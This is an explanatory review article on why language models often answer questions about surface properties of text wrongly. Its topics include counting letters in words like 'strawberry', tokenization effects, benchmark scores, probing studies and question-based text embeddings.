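# Language models' unreliability when asked about surface properties of text

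## What are surface properties, and why does it matter whether a model can answer questions about them?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Current models can write software and prove theorems, yet they often give wrong answers to questions about the form of a text, such as how many letters a word has, how long a paragraph is, or whether two words rhyme. The best-known example is asking how many r's are in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) recounts that, until recently, models confidently gave the wrong number. Many newer models get it right, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that recent models still make mistakes on small variants of the question.

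Whether a model can answer questions about surface properties matters because some researchers rely on the answers. They describe a text by a language model's answers to a long list of yes/no questions, then use those answers to search, sort or compare texts. If the answers about surface properties are unreliable, or the list includes no such questions, the description loses that part of the text.

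### Surface properties

A surface property is a fact about the form of a text, not its meaning. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used the term for what one can learn about a sentence just by looking at the pieces that make it up, with no knowledge of grammar or meaning. Their two examples were how many words a sentence has and which words they are. The term extends easily to how a text sounds and how common its words are. It also covers how a tokenizer splits the text. A tokenizer is the fixed program that cuts text into chunks before a language model receives it.

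| Property | Example question | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | How many r's are in "strawberry"? | 3 | A short program |
| Length | How many characters are in "strawberry"? | 10 | A short program |
| Word frequency | Is "house" a more common word than "strawberry"? | Yes | Word counts from a reference corpus |
| Rhyme | Does "cough" rhyme with "though"? | No | A pronouncing dictionary |
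| Tokenization | Into how many chunks does GPT-4's tokenizer split "strawberry"? | 3 | The tokenizer itself |

For letters and length, the program is very short. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, point out that "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" translates directly into the command count('r', 'strawberry'). This makes it odd that the seven language models they tested got, on average, more than a fifth of such counting questions wrong. Counting words also requires a rule for whether "well-known" is one word or two, but once that rule is fixed, the count is exact. Tokenization is also exact, given the right tokenizer.

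Word frequency is different because a program can count how often a word occurs in the text at hand, but it needs a large collection of other texts to estimate how common the word is in English. Conneau and colleagues, for instance, picked words that ranked between 2,000th and 3,000th by frequency in a collection of books. Some of those words would have ranked differently in a collection of newspapers, so a question about frequency has a definite answer only for a particular corpus.

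Identifying rhymes also requires information from outside the text, because English spelling is a poor guide to sound. "Cough" and "though" don't rhyme even though both end in "ough", and "blue" rhymes with "shoe" even though they share only the final "e". A program can compare the ending sounds of words by looking them up in a pronouncing dictionary. This doesn't settle every case, because accents differ and some words, such as "read", have two pronunciations, with the right one depending on the context.

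### What a model receives in place of letters

A person who looks at "strawberry" sees ten letters, but a language model receives tokens, which are chunks produced by a tokenizer and are often whole words or parts of words. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, uses a tokenizer called cl100k_base. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that this tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and passes them on as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Token 496 contains one r and token 15717 contains two, but the numbers don't indicate this. The model has to have learned during training that token 15717 contains two r's.

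Tokenizers split text by frequency, not spelling. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the 256 possible values of a byte (the basic unit of stored text). It repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to Barolo. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. The guide *Tokenization* gives the example of "unbelievable", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "un", "belie" and "vable", pieces that don't match the word's syllables. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of letter-level tasks, found that tokens were longer in English inputs, at about 3.2 characters each, than in random strings, at 1.9.

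Small changes around a word can change how a tokenizer splits it. Rabe and colleagues ran sixteen ways of writing "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokenizer, with and without capitals, leading spaces and punctuation marks, and got 22 different tokens in total. With an apostrophe in front, the pieces are "'s", "tr", "aw" and "berry". In the tokenizer of the later model GPT-4o, the word with a space before it, as in the middle of a sentence, is a single token with the number 101830. A reader sees the same ten letters each time, but a model has to learn the spelling of each version separately or learn that the versions are the same word.

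Different tokenizers can also split the same word differently. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* runs "antidisestablishmentarianism" through four of them. The two older ones keep "establishment" whole and produce five tokens. The tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o both produce six, but one splits the middle into "establish" and "ment" and the other into "est" and "ablishment". A question about tokenization therefore has to specify the tokenizer.

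Some questions about letters involve strings that span more than one token. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked models whether "raw" is part of "strawberry". It is, but GPT-4's tokenizer puts the "r" in the first token and the "aw" in the second.

### Embeddings and probes

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Computers can easily compare lists of numbers, so a search program can turn a query and a million documents into embeddings and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. An old and simple kind of embedding, the bag of words, records how often each word in a vocabulary occurs in the text. Anybody can read such an embedding, and it keeps a good deal of surface content. For example, if the vocabulary covers every word in the text, the numbers add up to the text's length in words.

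Most modern embeddings are opaque. A neural network trained on large amounts of text produces them, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and no single number in the list has a stated meaning. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) call them "essentially black-box representations" in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, and note that this is a serious drawback in fields such as neuroscience or medicine, where people want to know why two texts count as similar. Opaque embeddings do not start from letters either. According to OpenAI, its text-embedding-3 models use the same tokenizer as GPT-4, so they too receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry".

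To find out what an opaque embedding contains, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one property from a model's internal numbers. Conneau and colleagues sorted sentences of 5 to 28 words into six groups by length and trained a probe to identify the group from the embedding alone. With embeddings from one network trained to translate English into French, the probe was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 20.0% for always choosing the most common group. Length was largely recoverable even though the network wasn't trained to store it. It became harder to recover as the translation training went on, which suggests that opaque embeddings can also lose surface information. A successful probe shows that a property can be recovered from the numbers, but not that the model will answer correctly when asked about it in words.

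### A text as a list of answers

A question-based embedding tries to be readable and still capture meaning. Each of its numbers is the answer to one yes/no question about the text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a list of m questions, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, write the embedding of a text x as

e(x) = [a₁(x), a₂(x), ..., aₘ(x)]

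where aᵢ(x) is the answer to question number i. The answering model, the one that supplies these answers, may be a large language model or a smaller model that has learned to imitate one.

Oda and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health." and three questions:

1. Is it about health?
2. Is it about politics?
3. Does it describe research?

The answers are yes, no and yes, so the embedding is the list 1, 0, 1. A second sentence with the same embedding is "Research finds exercise healthy." It means nearly the same thing as the first but looks quite different. The longer sentence has nine words and 47 characters, while the shorter one has four words and 32 characters. The letter "o" appears four times in the longer sentence and not at all in the shorter one.

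None of this is left in the embeddings, and because the two lists are identical, no probe could recover it, however well trained. This is arguably an advantage for a search engine that should find texts on the same subject, but it is a defect for anyone who wants to tell a headline from a full sentence, or to study style or verse.

### Missing question or wrong answer

There are two ways to explain such a loss. The first is the missing question explanation, which fits the toy case because no question in the list is about length or letters. The obvious remedy is to add one, such as "Is it longer than six words?" The correct embeddings are then 1, 0, 1, 1 for the longer sentence and 1, 0, 1, 0 for the shorter.

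But suppose the answering model says yes for both sentences. The embeddings are identical again, even though the question is in the list. This is the wrong answer explanation, and Benara and colleagues name it as a limitation of their method, QA-Emb, which depends on a language model that can answer the chosen questions correctly. QA-Emb also relies on direct answers, which the model gives without writing out any reasoning first. Writing out intermediate steps, such as spelling a word letter by letter, takes more computing time for every question and every text.

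We can calculate how much information is lost when a model answers wrongly. Suppose that half of all texts are longer than six words, and that the model answers correctly with probability p, whether or not the text is longer. Its answer carries 1 − H(p) bits of information about this property, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A perfect model provides one full bit. At 90% accuracy the answer carries about 0.53 bits, at 75% about 0.19, and at 50%, where the answers are unrelated to the truth, none. An accuracy that sounds respectable can therefore still leave a poor record of the property. A model that was always wrong would also provide the full bit, since a probe could learn to reverse its answers.

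A question can be missing for different reasons, and they do not all call for the same remedy.

**The property does not fit a yes/no question.** This is rarer than it sounds. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, phrased five surface features of a sentence as yes/no questions, including "Does S contain 'the'?" and whether the sentence is longer than a given number of words. Any property that a program can compute and that has a limited number of possible values can be phrased the same way. The exceptions are probably properties with no sharp boundary, such as whether a sentence has a pleasing rhythm, and relations between two texts. For example, an answering model that receives one line of a poem at a time cannot tell whether that line rhymes with the next, although it could answer questions about each line's final sound.

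**Yes/no questions can capture some properties, but only with a great many questions.** Length is an example. Five questions of the form "Is it longer than n words?" are enough to sort texts into the six groups that Conneau and colleagues used, but recording the exact length of any text up to 1,023 words takes 1,023 such questions. That is more than the 861 in one of the smaller question sets that Oda and colleagues built, though far fewer than the 16,419 in the largest set they tested. In principle, ten questions would be enough, one for each binary digit of the word count, but they would be much harder to answer because the model would have to count the words exactly and convert the result to binary.

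**A few questions would capture the property, but the list doesn't include them.** This may well be the most common case because of how the lists are made. Oda and colleagues, who build on an earlier method called CQG-MBQA, group texts by similarity of meaning and have a language model write questions that distinguish one group from another. This procedure doesn't favour questions about surface properties, such as the use of the letter "o".

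The two explanations can also be linked. Benara and colleagues advise choosing questions that the answering model can answer accurately. A designer who follows that advice and finds that the model is bad at counting letters will remove the questions about letters. Anyone who later inspects the list will find those questions missing, even though they were removed because the model answered them wrongly.

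## How accurately do models count and locate letters, and what predicts their mistakes?

How often models get letter questions wrong varies a great deal with the question, which matters to a designer deciding whether to drop such questions from a list. Models from 2023 and 2024 usually counted a letter's occurrences in a short word correctly, but usually gave the wrong position for its last occurrence. Uzan and Pinter measured both with CharBench, a question set roughly 100 times larger than earlier letter-level tests.

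### Four tasks and seven models

Uzan and Pinter drew 175,000 strings from a general text collection, balanced across lengths from 4 to 10 characters, and used them in four kinds of question:

1. How many times does a letter occur? For "s" in "mississippi", the answer is 4.
2. How many different letters are there? For "balloon", the answer is 5.
3. Where does a letter first occur? For "e" in "cheese", the answer is 2, because positions start from 0.
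4. Where does a letter last occur? For "n" in "cinnamon", the answer is 7.

Uzan and Pinter prompted the models to reply with only the final number, so these are all scores for direct answers. The seven models came from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. Uzan and Pinter chose models with public tokenizers, which ruled out some of the strongest commercial models of the time.

| Model (release year) | Count a letter | Count distinct letters | First position | Last position |
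|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (2024) | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
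| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks, and even the best model got about one in ten answers wrong on it. On the position tasks, picking a position at random would be right about 16% of the time if word lengths are spread evenly from 4 to 10 letters. Mistral-7B did no better than that at finding a letter's last position, and two other models did only about five percentage points better.

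### What goes with the mistakes

To see which words cause trouble, Uzan and Pinter scored each answer as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then correlated these scores with properties of the word. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases, and a correlation near zero means that the property makes little difference. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Property | Count a letter | Count distinct letters | First position | Last position |
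|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | −0.099 | −0.301 | −0.136 | −0.180 |
| True answer | −0.340 | −0.099 | −0.170 | −0.126 |
| Number of tokens in the word | 0.009 | −0.108 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | n/a | n/a | −0.245 | −0.259 |

Models' errors in counting a letter depend most on the true count. GPT-4o is more likely to be wrong about a letter that occurs three times than about one that occurs once, while the number of tokens makes almost no difference. The averages over all seven models are similar, at −0.31 for the true count, −0.21 for word length and −0.05 for the number of tokens. Llama-3.3-70B is the exception, because its errors depend on word length and hardly at all on the true count.

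None of these correlations is large. Squaring −0.340 gives about 0.12, so the true count accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in whether GPT-4o gets a counting question right, too little to predict which particular words it will get wrong.

Every model found it harder to count the distinct letters in longer words. Several models also did much better when most of the letters in a word were different, with correlations above 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models. Uzan and Pinter take this to mean that such words are easier, but the models may have been giving roughly the word's length, which is the right answer whenever no letter repeats.

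When GPT-4o is asked for a letter's position, the best predictor of its errors is the length of the token that contains the letter. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer puts the "w" in "strawberry" in a two-letter token ("aw") and the "b" in a five-letter token ("berry"), so the "b" should be harder to locate, other things being equal. This effect of token length, rather than the number of tokens, is the clearest sign in CharBench that tokenization affects the answers.

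The weaker models' position errors look more like guessing habits. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B located a letter's last occurrence correctly more often when it was near the end of the word, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.47. Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to overestimate the position on this task, and a model that habitually guesses near the end will sometimes be right when the letter is there.

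They also checked whether different models fail on the same questions. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The overlap was negligible for counting a letter but substantial for finding its last position, which they interpreted as a sign of more consistent failures. However, much of this difference could come from the error rates alone. Two models that each fail on a random 20% of questions will overlap by about 11%, while two that each fail on a random 80% will overlap by about 67%. Most of the models got well over half of the last-position questions wrong, so their overlap would be large even if they failed at random.

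### Recognising letters and counting them

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, late 2024) had already pointed to repeated letters as the main problem. The study asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. The prompt included "strawberry" as a worked example, with the correct count of three r's. A model failed a word if it miscounted any letter. GPT-4o did best but still failed on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

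The models rarely reported a letter that wasn't in the word, and they were mostly right about letters that occurred once. The error rate jumped when a letter occurred twice, and most models could not correctly count a letter that occurred more than twice. Their wrong answers for repeated letters were mostly too low. Common letters caused more errors than rare ones because they are more likely to occur several times in a word.

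Fu and colleagues also found that errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters in a word (its length minus its number of distinct letters) than with its number of tokens. Across the eight models, the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 for repeated letters and from 0.14 to 0.30 for tokens. The models did about as badly on common words as on rare ones, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.02 for word frequency.

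Fu and colleagues then looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Error rates were similar whether both copies were in one token, like the two r's in "berry", or in different tokens. They concluded that models can recognise letters but struggle to count them, and that tokenization is not the main problem. CharBench's results support the conclusion about tokenization for counting letters, but not for locating them.

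This distinction matters when writing yes/no questions. "Does the word contain an r?" only requires a model to recognise the letter, while "Does the word contain at least three r's?" requires it to count, which many of these models did incorrectly.

### How guessing inflates a counting score

Counting scores may overstate the models' ability, because most letters in most words occur only once and a model can do well by always answering "1". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models on letter-counting questions where random guessing scores 33%, and the models did little better. The Gemma and Qwen models gave one fixed answer most of the time, typically "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

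The same habit could explain an odd result in CharBench. Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B by ten points at counting a letter, although it has a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Its accuracy also fell more steeply as the true count rose than any other model's (a correlation of −0.53), as one would expect if it often answered "1".

Counting questions that rule out such shortcuts are surprisingly hard to write. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a set with equal numbers of examples for every combination of word length and answer, so that length could not predict the answer. The queried letter alone still predicted it with a score of 0.46, because about half of the questions with the answer three were about the letter "e". The number of repeated letters in the word predicted it with a score of 0.59, since each letter in a word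 without repeats occurs only once. The final version used only words with exactly two repeated letters, and only letters that occur at every possible count. Uzan and Pinter balanced their strings by length, which does not rule out these other shortcuts.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The newest letter-level scores come from *SyntaxBench* (October 2026), which tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Several were nearly perfect at saying whether a string contains a given letter. The larger ones were also good at giving a string's length in characters. With four worked examples in the prompt and no written-out reasoning, Qwen3.5 scored 69.8% with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion.

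These models still almost always fail to locate characters by position in longer texts. In one task, models received a document of 200 to 500 words with a start and an end position, and had to return the characters in between. The best score was 6.75%, from a model that reasoned before answering.

The length task also seems to contradict CharBench on tokenization, but word length could account for much of the disagreement. Without worked examples or reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that form a single token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with that many tokens are also long, whereas CharBench stopped at ten characters. A better comparison is between English words and random strings of the same length, because tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces. Of 197 comparisons between English and random inputs, most of them matched for length, 25 showed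 a significant difference, and the random input was easier in 23 of those. Short tokens seem to help, as the CharBench results on positions would suggest, but in most comparisons the difference was too small to detect.

Much of the recent evidence on how large commercial models handle single words is anecdotal. Rabe and colleagues collected screenshots in November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failed on variants of the strawberry question. An extra "r" in the word and a stray parenthesis were enough to mislead Gemini. Further screenshots from January 2026 suggest that developers had trained recent models on the original question. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that they can count letters in other words. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that Google's AI Overview still found P's in the word "Google".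 Fu and colleagues rarely saw this kind of error, in which a model counts a letter that isn't in the word. These anecdotes show that the problem persists, but they don't give an error rate because people picked them for being failures.

In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) systematically tested larger models on practical tasks that depend on individual characters. They kept the logic of each task simple so that failures would mostly reflect trouble with the characters. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for some of the tasks.

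| Task | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a text into a log of keystrokes | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Recover a text from keystrokes, including backspaces | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mask phone, card and identity numbers | 59% | 54% | 98% |
| Answer questions about a map drawn in characters (Sokoban) | 48% | 79% | 98% |
| Read a Gomoku board for horizontal and vertical lines | 36% | 53% | 97% |
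| Encode and decode Morse and Caesar ciphers | 25% | 30% | 40% |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 could spell out a text but failed completely at putting one together from keystrokes. They also did badly at finding every difference between two grids of characters, a task that requires exact positions. GPT-4 scored 0.04 on the grid task and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.07, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-5 scored 0.98.

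GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so its scores don't measure direct answering. DeepSeek-V3's scores don't purely measure it either, because its replies to the Gomoku questions were about 2,200 tokens long. GPT-4's replies to the map questions were closer to direct answers, at 44 tokens. Exact scoring also counts a long output as wrong even if it has only a small error. GPT-5's cipher answers were exactly right only 40% of the time, but they were on average 96% similar to the correct text.

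*SubTokenTest* tests no model newer than GPT-5, and *SyntaxBench* tests only medium-sized open models, so neither gives a direct-answer letter score for the strongest commercial models of 2026.

### Counting until it breaks down

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) introduced Stable Counting Capacity, a test that covers much newer models but contains no words. A model receives a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and has to reply with the number of a's. The sequence gets longer until the model can no longer count it. Commas separate the letters, so the model doesn't have to work out which letters a longer token contains.

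The first version covered 126 model variants and tolerated small errors. At each stage, a model counted 16 sequences of roughly the same length and passed if its average error was below 5% of that length. The revised version, Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), covers 205 models and accepts only exact answers. It tests each length once, starting from 1. Dai and Fan then fit one accuracy above 50% for lengths up to a boundary τ and another below 50% for longer lengths. The counting capacity is the value of τ that makes the observed results most likely, so it can exceed a length at which the model made an isolated mistake.

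The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. Progress has been slow, as the medians by release year show:

| Release year | Median counting capacity | Median context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (four models) | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, grew about 80-fold over these years, while the median capacity grew 1.6-fold.

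Newer models do not always count higher. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 618, Claude Opus 4.7 to 158 and Claude Opus 5 to 179. Under the same condition, other models from 2026 also varied: Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94. Repeated runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small gaps between models mean little, but the drop after Opus 4.6 is far too large to be noise. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median was the same.

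Counting accuracy typically drops abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the model's counting capacity. Beyond that range, many wrong answers are round numbers, and some models are off by exactly 100. The separator between letters also affects counting. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's when they were separated by commas but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§).

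These capacities far exceed any letter count in an ordinary word. GPT-4o could count about 50 separate a's, yet it miscounted letters that occur two or three times in a word. This seems to be evidence against Fu and colleagues' view that the errors come from counting rather than tokenization.

But a word also differs from a row of a's because it mixes the target letter with others. Dai and Fan tested this in six open models by scattering the target item among different ones. The models' immediate answers were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts well within what they could manage when all the items were the same. These models therefore struggle to pick out one item among others and keep a tally, as counting the r's in "strawberry" requires, even when the items aren't hidden inside longer tokens.

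## What inside a model makes letter questions hard?

Researchers have proposed three causes for mistakes about letters. The tokenizer gives the model chunks of text instead of letters. Training text rarely spells words out, so the model has little to learn their letters from. And a network with a fixed number of layers may be bad at counting in one pass. More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different predictions. When every letter arrives as a separate token, models should count much better if the tokenizer is the main problem, but should still make mistakes if counting is.

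### Splitting the same string in different ways

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) kept the letters the same and changed how the tokenizer split them. They generated random strings of a's and b's and asked GPT-4o-mini to count one of the letters. They had no access to the tokenizer, so they varied the spacing and punctuation. In a plain string, the tokenizer usually groups two to four letters into a token. Spaces or commas put the letters in separate tokens, though often with the separator attached. With both quotation marks and commas around it, each letter gets a token that contains nothing else.

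Zhang and colleagues asked for a direct answer in one condition and told the model to write down a running count in the other. This is how often it counted the a's correctly:

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b b a | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
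| a, b, b, a | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Tokenization greatly affected the accuracy of the running count. On long plain strings, the running count was even less accurate than a direct answer and no better than random guessing (3–4%). This makes sense, because a running count only works if the model can tell which letters it is passing. All the wrong answers in that condition were too low, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a's that the model misses inside tokens such as "abaa".

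Direct answers benefited much less. Separating the letters raised accuracy from 30% to 56% on short strings, but on long strings the best format reached only 10% for a's and 14% for b's. Something other than the tokenizer must be limiting direct answers there.

The experiment probably overstates how much the tokenizer matters for ordinary words. Chunks such as "abaa" are rare in normal text, so a model has had little chance to learn which letters they contain, whereas "berry" is common. The effect also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping a running count, got 51% of the long plain strings right and 91% of those with commas. Full separation lowered its accuracy slightly to 87%, perhaps because the extra punctuation made its working longer.

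Even when every letter had its own token, some letters were easier to count than others. In strings of 80 to 100 letters, GPT-4o-mini counted z's correctly 62% of the time and e's 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that tokens for common letters carry more unrelated information, since "a", for example, is also a word.

### The case against the tokenizer

Xu and Ma reached the opposite conclusion about tokenization after testing nine models on 500 English words that averaged about nine letters.

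| Task | GPT-4o | Eight smaller open models |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 82.4% | 27.2–60.8% |
| Say whether a string is part of the word | 87.4% | 50.3–73.0% |
| Give the word's length | 92.0% | 26.0–74.6% |
| Count the distinct letters | 89.2% | 4.4–70.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second task, so some of the open models showed no sign of being able to do it. On the letter-counting task, all eight open models would have done better by always answering "1". The letter in question always occurred at least once, and 1.22 times on average, so the right answer must have been 1 for at least 78% of the words. Llama 3, for instance, reported two a's in "confusable", which has one.

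Xu and Ma then tried to remove the tokenizer's influence. They altered the words in thirteen ways, such as by putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, but no alteration helped all the models. They also overrode the tokenizer to split the word into single letters, and accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They concluded that tokenization was not the cause.

This conclusion is too strong, because separating the letters is an imperfect control. Ten of the thirteen alterations didn't separate them. For example, deleting the "w" from "strawberry" leaves "straberry", which a tokenizer can still cut into chunks of several letters. Where Xu and Ma did add separators, these may have merged with the letters into new tokens. They also made the input longer, which makes counting harder.

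Overriding the tokenizer to split a word into letters avoids the separators, but a model trained on "strawberry" in its usual chunks will rarely have processed the word as ten single-letter tokens. It may handle this unfamiliar input badly enough to cancel out any benefit from the separate letters. If the model is also bad at counting, splitting the word won't fix that.

Accuracy also varies with the wording of the question. GPT-4o's accuracy at counting a letter was 82.4% when Xu and Ma asked "How many r's in the word" and 93.4% when they asked how often the letter appears in it. Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% across six wordings. Xu and Ma rule out wording as the explanation for the models' errors because no rewording helped consistently, but differences this large make a small effect of tokenization hard to detect.

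A better test is to vary the tokenization during training, so that no way of splitting a word is unfamiliar. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this in *StochasTok* by training models on the same text split in several different ways. Models pretrained this way learned more about spelling than they do from ordinary tokenization. This suggests that a fixed tokenizer limits what a model learns about letters, even if splitting a word after training doesn't help.

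### How a token comes to carry its spelling

A model first looks up a learned embedding for each token. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained probes on these embeddings that could often detect whether a token contained a given letter. Itzhak and Levy (2022) partly reconstructed the spelling of words from a model's embeddings.

Kaushal and Mahowald suggested two ways a model could learn which letters a token contains. Some letters go with particular meanings or grammatical roles, as "-ly" does with adverbs. Tokenization also varies, so the same word can appear split into different pieces.

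Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the probing with a stricter method. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting length alone. To prevent this, they compared tokens of matching lengths, with chance at 50%. The probe was right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT, three older models. Kaushal and Mahowald had reported higher figures, but according to Sato and Sasano those were only for the letter z.

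To find out where the information comes from, Sato and Sasano trained small models on normal and altered text. The probe scored 66.7% for a model trained on normal web pages, and still scored 58.2% when they turned the training text into gibberish by replacing every letter at random. When they made each whole word a single token, the score on gibberish fell to 50%, so the information must have come from the tokenizer.

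The order in which a tokenizer merges letters affects which tokens occur side by side. If it merges "a" with "b" early on, a token ending in "a" will rarely be followed by one starting with "b". These patterns depend on the tokens' letters, and a model can pick them up even when the text means nothing.

English spelling is another source. Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter chunks, however common the chunks were. The probe's accuracy was at chance (50.1%) for chunks at the start of a word but reached 80.3% for later chunks, because the preceding chunk limits what can follow. For instance, "ck" tends to come after a short vowel. Meaning and grammar contributed less. Words such as "grab", "grasp" and "grip" share a sound and a meaning, but when Sato and Sasano removed such clues, accuracy fell by only three to four points.

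All these clues are indirect, and they work less well for longer tokens. The probe was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more. The models were small, so larger ones may rely on other clues, such as word lists and spelling guides in their training text.

### When letter skills appear in training

People almost never write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) compares this to common-sense facts that are too obvious to mention. A model can therefore learn much more about the fruit than about the letter r from the words around "strawberry".

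To see how slowly a model learns letters under these conditions, Cosma and colleagues trained small models on made-up words, each of them a single token. Twelve of their tasks involved letters, such as deleting a letter from a sentence or writing it backwards, though none involved counting. For a long time the models failed almost completely, and then they improved suddenly. The table shows how many training steps this took with four-letter words:

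| Parameters | 8,192 words | 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | more than 750,000 | more than 750,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

Models learned sooner if they were larger and later if their vocabularies were larger. Cosma and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which training gradually links tokens to their letters, and the skill appears once there are enough links. It predicts that the delay grows with the square root of the vocabulary size times the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the number of training steps by about 1.41, and in the table it multiplied them by 1.44 and 1.36.

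Sato and Sasano's probe improved steadily during training, with no sudden jump. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to 66.7% for the larger of their two models. The difference may lie in the scoring. Cosma and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the whole output was right, and their sentences had 16 words, or 64 letters if each word has four. If a model gets each letter right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will reproduce all 64 about 0.1% of the time. At 99% per letter, that rises to 53%. Steady improvement on individual letters would then look like a sudden jump in the score for whole sentences. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but they cite earlier work in which less strict measures turned upwards at the same point.

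Xu and Ma reject the idea that models lack training on letters. They gave models film reviews and other short texts written as separate letters, and the models judged the sentiment nearly as well as they did with normal text. But this task requires a model to assemble letters into words. Counting the r's in "strawberry" requires the reverse, recovering letters from tokens, and a model could be good at assembling words but bad at recovering letters.

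### Spelling out a token, layer by layer

Many models can still spell. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four open models three examples of the form "hello : h e l l o" and then a new token to spell. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, spelled 94.4% of the tokens perfectly, and Amber, the weakest model, spelled 58.9%.

Hiraoka and Inui used probes to look for a token's letters, first in its embedding and then further through the network. In Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but it did worse with each later letter. The embedding therefore seems to encode the start of a word much better than the rest.

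Next, the token passes through the layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. Hiraoka and Inui tried to predict the third letter of "token" by probing the model's internal numbers just after it had written "t o". The probe recovered the next letter fairly well from the early layers of these three models but less well from the middle layers, perhaps because the model was still identifying the task.

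Accuracy then rose sharply at a layer that Hiraoka and Inui call the breakthrough. In Llama 3, this layer was a little under halfway through the network. The model's attention to the token it was spelling peaked at the same layer. (Attention is the mechanism that lets a layer draw on other tokens in the text.) The sharp rise and the attention peak also coincided in Gemma and Qwen2.5. Accuracy kept rising in later layers, and the probe was nearly perfect by the last ones.

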